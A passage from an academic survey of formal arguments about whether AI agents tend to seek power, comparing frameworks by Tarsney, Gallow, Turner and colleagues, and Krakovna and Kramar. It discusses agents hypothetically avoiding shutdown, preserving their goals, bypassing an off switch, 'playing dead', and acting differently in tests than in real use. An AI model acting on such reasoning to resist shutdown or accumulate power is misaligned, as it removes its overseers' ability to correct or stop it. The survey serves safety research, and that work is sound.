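From any position, the agent can bring about certain *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of one outcome, and each position gives the agent a region of the triangle. Tarsney takes an agent to have more power if its region is larger, and he makes "larger" precise in four ways:

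| Relation | What the more powerful region contains | Convergence, according to Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | the whole of the other region, and more | strict |
| Interiority | the whole of the other region, without touching its own boundary | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | a copy of the other region with the outcomes relabelled, and more | weak |
| Permuted interiority | such a copy, without touching its own boundary | strict |

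These are his Propositions 1 to 4. The argument for inclusion is that extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, and that for any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller region. All sufficiently similar utility functions also rank it that way, and regularity gives them positive probability. Interiority guarantees a gain for every agent with a preference, because the agent can start from the best lottery in the inner region and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

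The size of that gain depends on the goal. Suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while another lets the agent raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/4 for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 has an expected value of 1/2 in the second position, compared with 1/3 in the first. It would accept a risk of up to 1/3 of a worthless outcome to reach the second position. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 has an expected value of 3/4 instead of 2/3, and would accept a risk of only up to 1/9.

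Tarsney thinks these relations partly vindicate the older claims about survival, information and resources. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and if a living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, survival ranks higher because its region includes that lottery. (This assumes that the outcomes don't record whether the agent is alive. If they do, an agent that wants to be off can't get that outcome by doing nothing.) Free information never shrinks the region, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. A resource that helps with every goal expands the region in all directions, though he considers this case more tenuous.

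Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply. The permuted relations apply more often but support weaker conclusions. Tarsney shows this with an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so it offers the upper lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, plus another lottery. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first, so it is equally likely to go either way.

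Propositions 3 and 4 also need a correction, because they allow any relabelling. For example, if a fixed lottery A gives three outcomes chances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and a fixed lottery B gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, rotating the labels turns either lottery into the other. Proposition 3 therefore implies that agents are equally likely to choose A or B. But an agent that values only one outcome prefers B if that outcome is the first, and A if it is the second or third. If nearly all agents are like this, about two thirds choose A. Replacing B with a small region around it creates the same problem for Proposition 4. Both propositions hold if the relabelling only swaps pairs of outcomes, which is the restriction Turner and colleagues put on their copies.

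### Two options that power cannot rank

For many pairs of positions, none of these four relations holds. Proposition 5 shows that no score can rank every pair and still predict what agents choose.

With three outcomes, the proof uses two options. Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

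| The agent | Utilities | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dislikes a single outcome | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| likes a single outcome | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that dislikes one outcome uses A to avoid it, and an agent that likes one outcome uses B to pursue it. A distribution can meet all three conditions and still consist almost entirely of either type. So if a score ranks A higher, nearly every agent chooses B under some permitted distributions, and the reverse is true if it ranks B higher. A score that ranks them equally is also wrong, since neither distribution makes them equally likely to be chosen.

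One score Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. A scores about 0.69 and B scores 0.65, but agents with a single favourite outcome still choose B.

An assumption about how utilities are distributed can determine how often A is better. If utilities are rescaled so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, A is better whenever the middle outcome is worth more than 1/3. When the original utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this is true two thirds of the time. POWER can likewise rank every pair of states because calculating it requires choosing a distribution of rewards first.

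With more outcomes, the choice of B affects the two types of agent by very different amounts. In the general version of the proof with 100 outcomes, B raises an agent's chance of getting its single favourite outcome from about 1% to 3%. An agent that dislikes a single outcome loses less than 1% of its expected utility by choosing B.

### Near-absolute power

*Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The agent's region is then the whole triangle, which includes the regions of both A and B, so no agent can do better anywhere else. Tarsney doubts that any real agent could have such power. But small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so *near-absolute* power is almost as attractive.

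Suppose option C lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 0.98, with 0.01 left for each of the others. Every agent with a preference between outcomes prefers C to B. An agent prefers A to C only if its middle outcome is worth more than about 0.98, and then by at most 0.01. Proposition 5 still applies to A and C, since a distribution could consist almost entirely of agents that prefer A, but a very small extra benefit from C would make those agents prefer C.

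Getting near-absolute power may still be too risky. Suppose an agent that has option B can instead try to gain absolute power, and a failed attempt leads to its worst outcome. If the agent likes only one outcome, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the agent dislikes only one outcome, the chance must be above 80%, because option B already gives it good prospects.

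Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about future AI systems if they will have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may not be very informative about systems in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

### Gallow's random desires

Absolute power may be impossible in principle if outcomes are described in enough detail to include the agent's own choices. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence whose desires give a number to every *world*, meaning every way things might turn out. In a *grand world* decision, the worlds record what the agent chose, so two different choices can never lead to the same world. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might then dislike interrupting its calculations to turn people's atoms into something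 else.

This detail rules out most of Tarsney's relations. Two choices with no outcomes in common share no lotteries, so inclusion and interiority fail. Permuted interiority also fails, because each choice gives zero probability to all the worlds that follow the other, which puts each choice's region on the boundary of the set of all lotteries. Only permuted inclusion can still hold. Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. He thinks such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction if we know nothing about the agent, so weak and strict convergence might survive, but absolute convergence would not.

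Gallow says that desires are *sampled randomly* if the values an agent assigns to different worlds are independent, have the same expected value, and are each distributed symmetrically around it. For some results he also assumes that these values have identical normal distributions (bell curves). These assumptions are stronger than Tarsney's, and they would make A at least as likely to be chosen as B. For every agent whose middle outcome is worth m, there is an equally likely agent whose middle outcome is worth 1 − m, and at least one of the two prefers A.

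The same mirror-image argument proves Gallow's Proposition 3, that an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two fixed plans. If an agent prefers the first plan, reversing its likes and dislikes produces an equally likely agent that prefers the second. But with three or more plans, some can be more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three such biases.

The agent is biased towards choices that *leave less to chance*. A choice that spreads its probability over many worlds is seldom the best or the worst, because good and bad worlds cancel out and its expected utility is close to the average. A choice that leads to a single world for certain has no such averaging, so it could be very good or very bad. Suppose one option leads to a single known world and two others each lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability. If desires are normally distributed, the certain option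 is best about 48% of the time and each of the others about 26%. Gallow's lower bound for n options is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so each of three options must be best at least 25% of the time.

The agent is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers it a different prize on each of ten days and ends when it takes one. If the values of the ten prizes are independent and come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best with probability 1/10, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

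Finally, in many decisions the agent is biased towards *preserving its desires*. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible outcomes: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be the best, the agent keeps its desires with probability two-thirds. The structure is the same as in the earlier choice between two doors, and changing desires is unattractive because it removes an option.

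*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against explaining goal preservation this way, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so doesn't fail to take a necessary means to a goal it has. In Gallow's example, however, the agent evaluates the change beforehand, using the desires it still has. If it prefers to end up with b, then choosing the change lowers its expected utility at the moment of choice. The objection therefore applies only if means-end rationality doesn't require an agent to maximise expected utility at that moment.

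### Why the biases may not be enough

Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence might have random desires, but denies that these biases make catastrophe the default outcome. Part of his reason is that a choice can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either number.

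He also doubts that the biases favour the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own thinking could make its future choices harder to predict, which would leave more to chance. Eliminating humanity might remove a threat, but the plan could depend on how people respond. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, since other agents tend to force an agent to make decisions.

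Some people have told Gallow that power would cost a superintelligence little. He answers that this assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. He adds that if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without cost, then power is useful only in the trivial sense that cost-free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his own results are simple but not empty, because they show that agents may accept costs or risks to gain power.

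Gallow's example of Russian roulette separates having more choices from staying alive. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most twice and its desires are normally distributed. Its three plans are then best with these probabilities:

| Plan | Probability that it is best |
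|---|---|
| take the safe option at once | 0.36 |
| play once, then take the safe option | 0.33 |
| play twice | 0.31 |

The safe plan is the most likely of the three, but the agent plays in the first round with probability 0.64 because the other two plans both begin with playing. In the model, death is no worse than survival on average.

### Plans and first steps

The roulette table also shows why comparing single plans can mislead. Jeremy Gillen makes this point in an exchange in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, where he compares a plan of a million small changes to the world with a plan that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. By Gallow's Proposition 3, each plan is equally likely to be preferred to the other. But nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what instrumental convergence means.

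Gillen is right about what we should count, and Gallow's own prize example counts first steps in this way. Earlier in the exchange, Gallow said that there may be more plans for gaining power but that these plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. Gillen's comparison removes both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same with better technology. But this doesn't show that the best plan is more likely to begin with better technology. If both first steps lead to the same number of results, and each result's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best plan is equally likely to begin with either.

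Gillen's example becomes more convincing without the independence assumption. Suppose an agent can use a fine knob to set a dial to −1, 0 or 1, or a coarse knob to set it to −10, 0 or 10. If each combination of knob and position has its own independent value, neither knob has an advantage. But suppose the agent doesn't care which knob it uses, values neighbouring positions almost equally, and has unrelated values for positions ten units apart. The coarse knob is better whenever −10 or 10 is the best of its three positions, which is about two thirds of the time. The coarse knob gives the agent more power but no more choices, and none of Gallow's three biases covers this.

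Most plausible goals do treat similar worlds alike, so this is a serious objection to the independence assumption. But dropping the assumption doesn't always strengthen the case for convergence:

| Decision | Independent values | Similar worlds valued almost alike |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a later prize | 9/10 | 1/2, if the nine later prizes are similar |
| Keep current desires | 2/3 | about 3/4, if the agent hardly cares whether its desires change |
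| Play Russian roulette first | 0.64 | 1/2, if all deaths are similar and so are all safe endings |

Waiting loses its advantage because nine similar prizes count as little more than one option. The agent becomes more likely to keep its desires, because changing them gains it almost nothing if it wants a and makes it miss the better prize if it wants b. In roulette, the agent now takes the safe option if it prefers living and plays if it prefers dying.

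### The three frameworks compared

| | Turner and colleagues | Tarsney | Gallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a goal is | a reward for each state, added up or averaged over time | any utility function over final outcomes | any desires over worlds |
| Can different choices lead to the same outcome? | yes | yes | not in grand world decisions |
| How goals are weighted | equally within each orbit | by any symmetric, regular distribution without uniform utilities | by independent distributions symmetric around a common average |
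| What is proved | certain actions are optimal for most reward functions | larger regions attract agents, but some pairs can't be ranked | any two fixed plans are equally likely to be preferred, but some are more likely to be best |

All three frameworks specify an agent's alternatives before determining which one it would choose. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's informal argument doesn't specify them. That argument depends on the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. One view is that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, and on the best version of this view, it does so only in comparison with some other action. If an agent wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources might promote that goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with going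 straight to the shop. Sharadin concludes that neither this view nor its main rival supports Bostrom's premise. His criticism doesn't refute the theorems, but anyone who applies them has to say what else the agent could do.

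## Do imperfect and trained agents show the same tendency?

Turner and colleagues, Tarsney, and Gallow all study agents that choose the best option for their goal. No trained system does this reliably, so Turner and Tadepalli asked whether the tendency to seek power requires optimality. They found that it depends instead on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice, a property they call *retargetability*.

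### Redirecting a choice

In the earlier example of two doors, the first door leads to end state A and the second lets the agent choose between B and C. A decision procedure takes a parameter, usually a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing each door. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from the first door to the second if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours the first door into one that favours the second.

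It is *n-fold retargetable* if, within each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every parameter that favours the first door into one that favours the second.
- The result is always a permitted parameter.
- Two different permutations never give the same result, even if they start from different parameters.

Theorem 3.6 then implies that every orbit has at least n times as many parameters that favour the second door as favour the first. The proof generalises the earlier count for shutdown. Each permutation turns the parameters that favour the first door into equally many that favour the second, and the third condition ensures that the resulting sets don't overlap.

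Without the third condition, the majority could disappear. Three of the six orders might favour the first door, and each might have two partners that favour the second. If these partners overlap, the other three orders can serve as all six partners, and the orders split three to three instead of two to one.

The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a procedure with no goal that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the first door only if the number is 1. It is fivefold retargetable because swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers moves its choice away from the first door.

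### Satisficers, minimisers and random choice

Many decision procedures depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, not on their labels. Examples include a *satisficer*, which picks at random among the options that are good enough, and a *Boltzmann* agent, which favours better options but sometimes picks worse ones, with a temperature that sets how random it is. Turner and Tadepalli prove that all such procedures tend to choose from the larger of two sets of options if it contains n copies of the smaller set and swapping the smaller set with any of these copies leaves the full set of options unchanged.

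The table counts how many of the six orders of the values 10, 5 and 0 make each door more likely.

| Procedure | First door | Equal | Second door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best end state | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks the worst end state | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisficer that accepts anything above 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 100 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Picks an end state at random | 0 | 0 | 6 |
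| Always picks A | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In every row but the last, the agent takes the second door with probability 2/3 on average over the six orders, because the procedure treats all three end states alike. (Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the orders favour the second door for the satisficer too. By their figures, only one third do and the rest are ties, but the theorem still holds because no order favours the first door.) Making an agent less ambitious therefore doesn't remove the tendency. The agent that always picks A is the exception, because changing its goal doesn't affect what it does.

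Choosing an outcome at random is very different from moving at random, just as driving to a random destination, in Turner and Tadepalli's comparison, differs from turning the steering wheel at random. In the earlier example with ten junctions, each with an exit to the same "off" state, an agent that picks one of the three end states at random and goes there leaves the machine on with probability 2/3, compared with 1/1,024 for an agent that picks a random move at each junction. The result therefore assumes that the agent is competent enough to reach the outcome it selects.

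A learning agent has to acquire that competence. Turner and Tadepalli's simplest case is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions to learn how much reward each gives. Their learner usually takes the action that looks best and, with probability ε, tries another at random. With five actions, it is fourfold retargetable from any one action to the other four. Their proof relies on there being enough trials that the learner has very likely found the best action. At ε = 0.1, the chance of not finding it in 100 trials is at most 8%.

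A simpler argument works for any number of trials, as long as the learner treats all five actions alike at the start. If it ends up choosing the first action with probability above 1/2, swapping that action's reward with another's makes it choose the other action with the same probability. The four swaps give four different reward functions, because two actions can't both have a probability above 1/2.

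### Leaving the first room

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can begin by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. If goals reward only the first action, a maximiser picks one of the four actions other than "down" for at least four times as many goals as it picks "down".

But if the player will die unless he climbs down, most goals that reward what happens later favour "down", because it keeps more outcomes available. So the prediction depends on whether changing the goal redirects the agent to different actions or to different outcomes.

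Turner and Tadepalli then consider goals that reward the screen visible after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room, since each combination of room, score and inventory looks different. If the screens that the player can see only by leaving outnumber the others n to one, then the number of goals for which a maximiser leaves is at least n times the number for which it stays. They prove this bound, but they argue that n is large from the game's design, without counting the screens.

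A more realistic goal gives points for each item the player holds at the end. In the first room, the player can get only a key. A learner that can also explore the next three rooms can finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if this learner stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave. However, they also assume that every item has a positive value. This makes a sword and a key worth more than a key alone, so a maximiser leaves whatever the values are, and the swap isn't needed.

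DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game. It never reached the first key, so it never received a reward for any item, and changing the items' values would have made no difference to its training. DQN is therefore like the agent that always picks A. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from published scores and did not test DQN with different rewards. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that is much better at exploring, to be highly retargetable.

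Their argument about AI combines steps with very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| An n-fold retargetable procedure has an n-to-one majority in every orbit | proved |
| Procedures that depend only on expected utilities are retargetable towards sets with more copies | proved |
| A maximiser of the final screen usually leaves the first room | proved, if far more screens lie outside |
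| DQN can't be retargeted out of the first room | inferred from its scores |
| Go-Explore is more retargetable than DQN | argued informally |
| Better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, and will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world | speculation, which they label as such |

They also conjecture that an algorithm that approaches an optimal policy shows the tendency after a finite number of steps. This is true for any single orbit without ties, because it contains finitely many goals and the algorithm eventually settles on the right side for each. But ties can break either way, and some orbits may take far longer than others, so no fixed number of steps need be enough for all of them. (The power-law experiment with unfinished policies doesn't test this conjecture.)

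### Goals that fit the training

Designers don't choose rewards at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals that fit the agent's training. They assume the agent learns some reward function, and call a reward function *training-compatible* if it makes the agent's action the best one in every state visited during training.

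Their example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. Rewards in unvisited states did not affect what the agent received in training. They therefore argue that one can swap these rewards freely and still have a goal compatible with training. They then place the agent in an unvisited state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unvisited states.

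Some of those are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep coming back to them. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to such a state, with a visit on the very next step counting as 1. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If V is greater than 1, the swap works as follows:

1. Suppose shutting down is best. Then the shutdown reward is at least V times the recurrent state's reward, and so it is the larger of the two.
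2. Swap the two rewards. Going to the recurrent state now earns at least V times the larger reward, while shutting down earns the smaller one once.
3. Shutting down is therefore no longer best.

Step 1 excludes ties in which both rewards are zero. If n recurrent states meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour avoiding it. These partners are all different because the larger reward moves to a different state in each. Theorem 3.6 then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

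The condition on V is easy for a patient agent to meet. If a state takes k steps to reach and the agent can then stay there, V is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). With k = 10, V is above 1 once γ exceeds about 0.82, and is about 91 at γ = 0.99. If Start in the fork were the new state and γ were 0.9, all four inner states of the rooms would meet the condition, so at least 4/5 of compatible goals would favour avoiding shutdown.

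### Being paid once for shutting down

The 4/5 figure conflicts with the earlier finding that, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, some orbits in the fork favour shutdown over entering a given room. They conflict because the two models treat X differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, a terminal state loops back to itself, so the agent collects its reward at every later step, whereas in Krakovna and Kramar's model the agent collects that reward once and receives nothing afterwards.

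This change favours survival even when there is only one alternative. Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter a state where it can stay forever, and the two rewards are independent and uniform over some range. At γ = 0.9, staying on is better with these probabilities:

| Shutdown reward | Rewards from 0 to 1 | From −1/2 to 1/2 | From −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| collected once | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
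| collected at every step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one alternative, n/(n + 1) guarantees only 1/2. The rest of the 0.95 comes from assuming that rewards are never negative, so running longer can only add to the total. If every reward is negative, running longer lowers the total, and the agent nearly always shuts down.

If the shutdown state loops, its visit count is 1/(1 − γ), and no other state can have a higher one. A recurrent state can match it only if the agent can enter that state on the next step and stay there. Such states still provide a partner for each goal that strictly favours shutdown, but the swap is no longer guaranteed to work for states further away. The fork has no such state next to Start, so n falls from four to zero at every γ below 1. With average reward, the delay doesn't count, so n rises to three, one for each inner state with a loop.

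The right version depends on the goal. Collecting the reward once amounts to giving every moment after shutdown a value of zero. This suits a goal about what the agent itself does or collects, but not a goal about the world, such as keeping a house free of fire, which can remain satisfied after the agent is off.

### The way in and the way back

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state visited in training. The proof doesn't seem to depend heavily on this assumption. If the agent could go back, the visited states would no longer count towards n, because their rewards can't change, but every unvisited recurrent state would still give a partner.

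The opposite direction causes more trouble, because the swap can turn a goal that is compatible with training into one that isn't. Suppose that during training the agent could have left its task, which is worth 5 in total, and walked through a gate to the new state. One compatible goal gives a reward of 4 for shutting down and 0 everywhere else beyond the gate. At γ = 0.9, going through the gate to shut down is worth about 3.2, so staying on task is best. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of a state where the agent can stay forever raises the value of going through the gate to about 32. An agent with the swapped goal would have left its task during training, but the trained agent stayed, so the swapped goal isn't compatible.

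The swap is therefore safe if the agent couldn't reach the new states during training, or if "compatible" refers only to rewards it actually received. Otherwise, if an agent passed up a chance to escape, that is evidence against exactly the goals that would make it avoid shutdown. The evidence is weaker if the agent didn't know what was beyond the gate.

### Which compatible goal does training produce?

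To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. No uniform distribution exists if rewards can be arbitrarily large, but it is enough to make the weaker assumption that swapping the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change how likely a goal is. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, remarks that their result still relies on an idealisation, which is now compatibility with training instead of optimality.

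Experiments with small agents support the assumption that training produces a goal, but are evidence against that goal being drawn uniformly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in sequence. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even between objects they had never seen.

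Shape usually affected those preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the two stages could change the result significantly. An agent trained to find red crosses is therefore more likely to value an unseen blue cross than an unseen blue ring, though swapping the values of those two objects wouldn't change anything it experienced in training. The mazes had no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether such patterns make shutdown more or less attractive.

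The training method also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that is meant to find cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the corner of the maze, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese. The paper's first theorem implies that ordinary training, which maximises average reward, can produce a mouse that always goes to the corner if the two goals conflict in 1% of training mazes and training stops within 2% of the best possible score.

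Their second theorem covers training against an adversary that looks for mazes where the agent's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. If the agent's worst regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its average score under the true goal is within the same margin of optimal for any mix of mazes from the same collection. In their experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

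Such training reduces the number of unvisited states, which the n/(n + 1) result relies on. But the designers must be able to create the relevant situations and reward the right behaviour in them. For shutdown, they would have to include situations in which the agent could really avoid being shut down.

Another approach is to train the tendency away directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The reward encouraged the agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length and to choose at random between different lengths. They learned to do this almost perfectly and still performed nearly as well as possible within each length. If an agent is equally likely to choose a short or a long life whatever its goal, no swap of rewards can make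 it favour the long one. Retargetability then produces no tendency towards longer lives, although the agent can still be retargeted between tasks.

### What the agent and the human can't see

Real agents rarely see the whole state. Theorem 3.6 doesn't require them to, and the Montezuma's Revenge example bases rewards on screens. But Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

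Limited information can give an agent another reason to avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a human who want the same thing but may see different parts of the situation. For example, an AI wants to install an update and can see which version it has, while the human can see how busy the server is. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two can't talk.

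| Value of installing | Server quiet | Server busy |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Version 2 | −6 | 3 |

The AI can install the update immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If it always waits, the human never learns the version, and the human's best option is to allow the update when the server is busy, for an average of 0.5. The best joint plan averages 1.75. The AI installs version 1 immediately and waits only with version 2, so the human knows which version it has when it waits. Under this plan, the AI bypasses the off switch half the time, including when the server is busy and stopping version 1 would have been better.

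The AI does this for one particular goal that it shares with the human, so the result doesn't depend on counting goals. More information isn't a reliable remedy either, since the paper proves that giving more to either side can make the AI wait less often as well as more often.

### Small changes to the environment

Krakovna and Kramar assume a sharp break between training and the new situation. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that used to shut down still does so when its environment changes only slightly. Their first result concerns nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose every policy within 0.1 of optimal shuts down within 20 steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within 0.05 of optimal does so within 21 steps, provided that no other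 state closely resembles shutdown.

The result fails without this condition. Gunter and colleagues add a state in which the agent "plays dead". This state has almost the same rewards and transitions as shutdown, but the agent has a tiny chance of leaving it at each step. They then redirect every transition that led to shutdown to this state. The environment has hardly changed by their measure, yet the agent never shuts down. Because no route to real shutdown remains, the example shows a weakness in the measure of similarity more than a change in the agent's preferences.

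The definition of safety is also lenient. Any agent counts as safe if each of its moves carries an added one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown, because it then shuts down within 1,000 steps on average, whatever it does in the meantime. An agent that resists for a while and then stops also counts as safe.

The second result applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model, and needs neither a reward function nor optimality. Each state includes the model's internal representation of its input, and each action is the next piece of text. If the environment changes by a small enough amount d, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than B × d, where

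B = (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states).

λ measures how slowly the agent moves towards shutdown. If it has a 50% chance of shutting down at every step, λ is 0.5 and B is 6 for a single shutdown state. If the chance is 1%, λ is 0.99 and B is 10,100, so the bound could be useless even for a change of 0.0001.

The measure of change also grows with the number of states and with how sharply the model responds to its input. Gunter and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as models improve, because a more capable model can more easily tell a test from real use, and its internal representations of the two will then be further apart.

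## Do the theorems predict what actual AI systems do?

A theorem that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown does not predict that a given system will avoid it. Thorstad explains this gap by distinguishing goal realisation from goal pursuit, since something can help with many goals even if not many agents are likely to pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, which he calls *catastrophic goal pursuit*: many agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people pursue money, for example, but very few want to rule the world.

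Turner and colleagues proved nothing about catastrophic goal pursuit. The counts of reward functions are relevant to goal pursuit, but they can be used to predict it only if each swapped goal is about as likely as the original.

### From staying on to taking over

In the usual argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance answers the objection that people could switch off an AI system that tried to take power from them. This answer matters only if some system would try to take power, which is an earlier and more disputed step of the argument. A theorem about shutdown avoidance supports only the later step. Thorstad calls this *premise shifting*.

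Turner and colleagues' conjecture that patient agents accumulate resources at others' expense would fill the gap. One possible defence is that options require resources, and people might use theirs to take away the agent's options. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that a world without people may offer an agent fewer options. He adds that an agent can value its options, as people do, without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them. Counting goals can't settle this, because a goal that only slightly favours staying on counts as much as one that favours it enough to justify a war. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems do cover taking resources from others, but only when the agent cares little enough about what happens to those others, which is the point in dispute.

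### What an agent would do with other goals

Thorstad's other objection starts from an agent in the fork with the rewards in the first row below. Each later row swaps the first row's reward of 3 with the reward of one other state. The best moves listed are for a patient agent.

| X | Start | L0 | L1 | L2 | R0 | R1 | R2 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | shut down |
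| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | left |

The full orbit has 1,680 members. With average reward, avoiding shutdown is strictly better for 1,210 of them, shutting down is strictly better for 321, and the two are equally good for the rest. But the agent in the first row shuts down no matter how patient it is, because it maximises its own rewards and the other 1,679 reward functions have no influence on it. Thorstad calls facts about swapped rewards "motivationally inert".

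The count would still be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other reward functions. Thorstad doubts this for any agent that learns its values reasonably well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to swap his values so that he prefers a crime, but it hardly raises the chance that he will commit one.

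### When might the count still be informative?

Defenders can treat the count as a prior, a starting estimate for someone who knows little about the agent's goal. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* asks how probable it is that avoiding shutdown is optimal, given some beliefs about what the agent wants.

The answer depends on how strongly design and training favour the original goal over its swapped versions. Suppose a goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour staying on, and the designers are k times as likely to produce the original as any one of those versions. The odds of staying on are n to k. With three versions and k = 10, shutdown is more likely. With 1,000 versions and the same k, staying on is favoured by 100 to 1. A large number of versions can therefore outweigh a fair amount of care in design, provided that k doesn't grow along with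 n. In Thorstad's crimes example k does grow, because a longer list of crimes only divides the same small chance of a bad character into more parts.

A different reply is that almost any useful goal gives an agent some use for power, and designers will find it hard to specify which ways of getting it are unacceptable. Stuart Russell imagines a system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person to speed up its trials. Thorstad accepts that rewards can go wrong in this way when people write them as simple formulas. But he gave the same goal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the model refused to consider inducing tumours and explained why. The reply therefore holds only if future systems either get their goals from crude formulas or understand the exceptions without acting on them. GPT-4o's answer makes the first possibility less plausible. It is weak evidence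 about the second, because it shows only what the model wrote in a conversation.

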